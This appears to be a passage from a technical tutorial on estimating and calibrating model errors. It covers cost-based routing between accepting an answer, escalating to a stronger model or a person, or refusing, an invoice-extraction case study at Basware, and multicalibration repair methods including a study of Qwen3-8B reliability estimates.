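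According to *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026), scaled scores have the same distribution for every input if the errors differ only in size and the estimator gets those sizes exactly right. Coverage is then close to the target for each input. Scaling doesn't correct for errors that are lopsided for some inputs or cluster around two values.

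### Choosing the cheapest action

A fixed error tolerance doesn't account for how bad a refusal would be. If the user can assign a numerical loss to each outcome and the error estimates are calibrated, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow's 1970 rule for weighing errors against refusals.

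Suppose a wrong answer costs $50, a refusal $8, asking a person $4 and asking a stronger model $0.50. People and stronger models also make mistakes, so the expected cost of asking either one includes $50 times its chance of error.

| Estimated error: base model, stronger model, person | Accept | Stronger model | Person | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 0.3%, 1% | $0.25 | $0.65 | $4.50 | $8 | Accept |
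| 10%, 2%, 1% | $5.00 | $1.50 | $4.50 | $8 | Stronger model |
| 40%, 35%, 2% | $20.00 | $18.00 | $5.00 | $8 | Person |
| 50%, 45%, 20% | $25.00 | $23.00 | $14.00 | $8 | Refuse |

The break-even rule for rerouting an input to a stronger model is:

reroute if (base model's error − stronger model's error) > extra cost / cost of a wrong answer

Here the right side is 0.50/50, or 1 percentage point. The stronger model may fail on the same input, so a high estimated error for the base model doesn't by itself justify rerouting. A good router needs an error estimate for each model, as in the routing experiments with probes described earlier. The extra cost is the full price of the stronger model if the base model has already answered, but only the difference between the two prices if the router decides beforehand.

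Rerouting also sends the stronger model inputs that are harder than average, so a user who sets a threshold for accepting its answers should calibrate the threshold on rerouted inputs. *LEC* (2025) develops thresholds that control the error rate among accepted answers, for single models and for routing systems.

A person's time is often limited as well as expensive. If doctors can check only 50 X-rays a day, they should check the ones where their review helps most compared with the next-best action. These aren't always the ones with the highest estimated error, since an X-ray the model can't read may be unreadable to a doctor too.

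Collecting labels can make future inputs cheaper to handle, though it doesn't help with the current one. Suppose 500 new labels cost $2,000 and would cut the base model's error on inputs like those in the third row from 40% to 5%. Accepting the model's answer would then cost $2.50 per input, compared with $5 for a person, so the labels would pay for themselves after 800 inputs. If they cut the error only to 30%, they would save nothing, because sending these inputs to a person would still be cheaper. They also save nothing if the error is mostly noise. Labels cost less when a person is already handling the inputs.

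### Reading invoices at Basware

Basware, a Finnish software company, uses a model to extract information from PDF invoices. When the system flags an extraction as unreliable, the invoice goes to manual inspection, which reduces the company's profit. In *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023) built an error estimator to reduce manual inspections without letting more errors through.

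The base model is a committee of six image networks. Each network produces a heatmap showing where it locates a field, such as the tax or the invoice number. Five fields matter for deciding whether an invoice can skip inspection. For each one, a small network compares the six heatmaps and summarises them in 24 numbers. Kivimäki and colleagues added 27 simple statistics per field, such as how much the heatmaps disagree, which makes 51 features per field and 255 in total. Because errors in different fields are related, boosted trees use all 255 features together to predict whether all five fields are right. A final curve calibrates the result.

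The dataset contained about 240,000 single-page invoices with known answers. Two sets of 40% each were used to train the small networks and the boosted trees, 10% to fit the calibration curve, and the last 10% to test.

| | Old confidence score | Error estimator |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.795 | 0.911 |
| Area under the accuracy curve | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| Invoices processed automatically at the same error rate | 65.6% | 73.2% |

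The share of invoices needing inspection fell from 34.4% to 26.8%, which cut manual work by about 22%. The estimator added roughly 0.1 seconds per invoice and required no change to the base model.

The old score came from hand-written rules, while the estimator learned from a large number of labelled invoices, so fitting a better curve to the old statistics might have produced some of the gain. The test invoices were also a random sample with layouts the system already recognised, and performance could be worse on new layouts. On the other hand, Kivimäki and colleagues note that some of the "errors" were mistakes in the human labels. They suggest looking for such mistakes among invoices where confidence was high but the answer was marked wrong.

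### Repairing the predictions

In a two-class problem, a difference between the estimated loss and the self-estimate means that the probability itself is wrong, as an earlier section showed. A developer can correct such errors one group at a time:

1. Fit an error estimator to held-out losses and find a group where its estimate differs from the self-estimate.
2. Compare the model's average probability in that group with the observed frequency, and shift the predictions to close the gap.
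3. Recompute the losses and self-estimates, and look for another group.
4. Stop when the remaining gaps could be due to chance, and test the result on new data.

In the lending example, half the applicants are salaried, so raising their predictions from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the average squared loss by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. Lowering the predictions for self-employed applicants to 0.65 reduces the loss by the same amount.

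The loop has to repeat because groups overlap. If many young applicants are self-employed, correcting predictions for the self-employed also changes predictions for young applicants and may create a new gap. But each correction lowers the squared loss, so the loop eventually stops if every correction must lower it by some minimum amount.

### Repairing the error estimator for a language model

The same loop can correct an error estimator that is wrong for some groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, applied it to estimates of whether answers by Qwen3-8B were correct. The starting estimates were poorly calibrated. At each step, the loop looks at answers from one group with the same estimate and computes:

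value of a correction = share of all answers × (estimate − observed accuracy)²

It corrects the case with the highest value and repeats. In the basic version, this value is exactly how much the Brier score falls.

Earlier work used topics as the groups. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning. A second language model answered yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step.

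Correcting estimates by topic alone can leave them too high for some answers and too low for others, even when the average is about right. Among computer-security questions with an estimated accuracy of 70% to 80% after this correction, the average estimate was 76.1% and the actual accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not. This example covers fewer than 100 answers, but the Brier scores on four full datasets support the same conclusion.

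| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One curve for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using topics and reasoning groups together lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. Most of the total improvement came from the single curve, so a developer should start with it. On three of the datasets, reasoning groups alone did nearly as well as both together. Topics mattered more on PopQA.

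Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can help only if they reveal errors the existing groups don't, and even then they may not help. The method needs readable reasoning and labelled answers to the kind of questions the model will receive. The reasoning's features must correlate with the estimator's mistakes, but the reasoning doesn't have to describe accurately how the model reached its answer.

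### Boosting without repeated rounding

The standard loop rounds predictions into bins at every step to compare similar ones. The bins need to be narrow enough to reveal errors but wide enough to contain the examples needed to measure them. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a method that rounds only once, at the end. In each round, a regression uses the original features and the previous round's prediction to make a new prediction. The process stops when a round reduces the squared loss by less than a set amount.

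If the starting loss is 0.16, the minimum improvement is 0.01 and each regression finds the best fit in its family, there can be at most 16 updates. The guarantee on the result depends on the same setting. When the regressions are flexible enough to correct each bin separately in either direction, the multicalibration error for groups of inputs is at most:

√(minimum improvement) + 1 / number of bins

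With a minimum improvement of 0.01 and ten bins, the bound is 0.2, which is too loose to be useful. Using 40 bins and a minimum improvement of 0.000625 lowers the bound to 0.05, but the process could then take up to 256 updates. These figures assume unlimited data. More flexible regressions give a better bound but need more examples to avoid overfitting.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon question whether a separate repair step is always worthwhile, because it uses labelled data that could have helped train the base model. They cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary calibration methods gave better multicalibration on some tasks than holding data back for a repair. A developer who controls the training should therefore compare the repaired model with one trained on all the data and recalibrated with a single curve.
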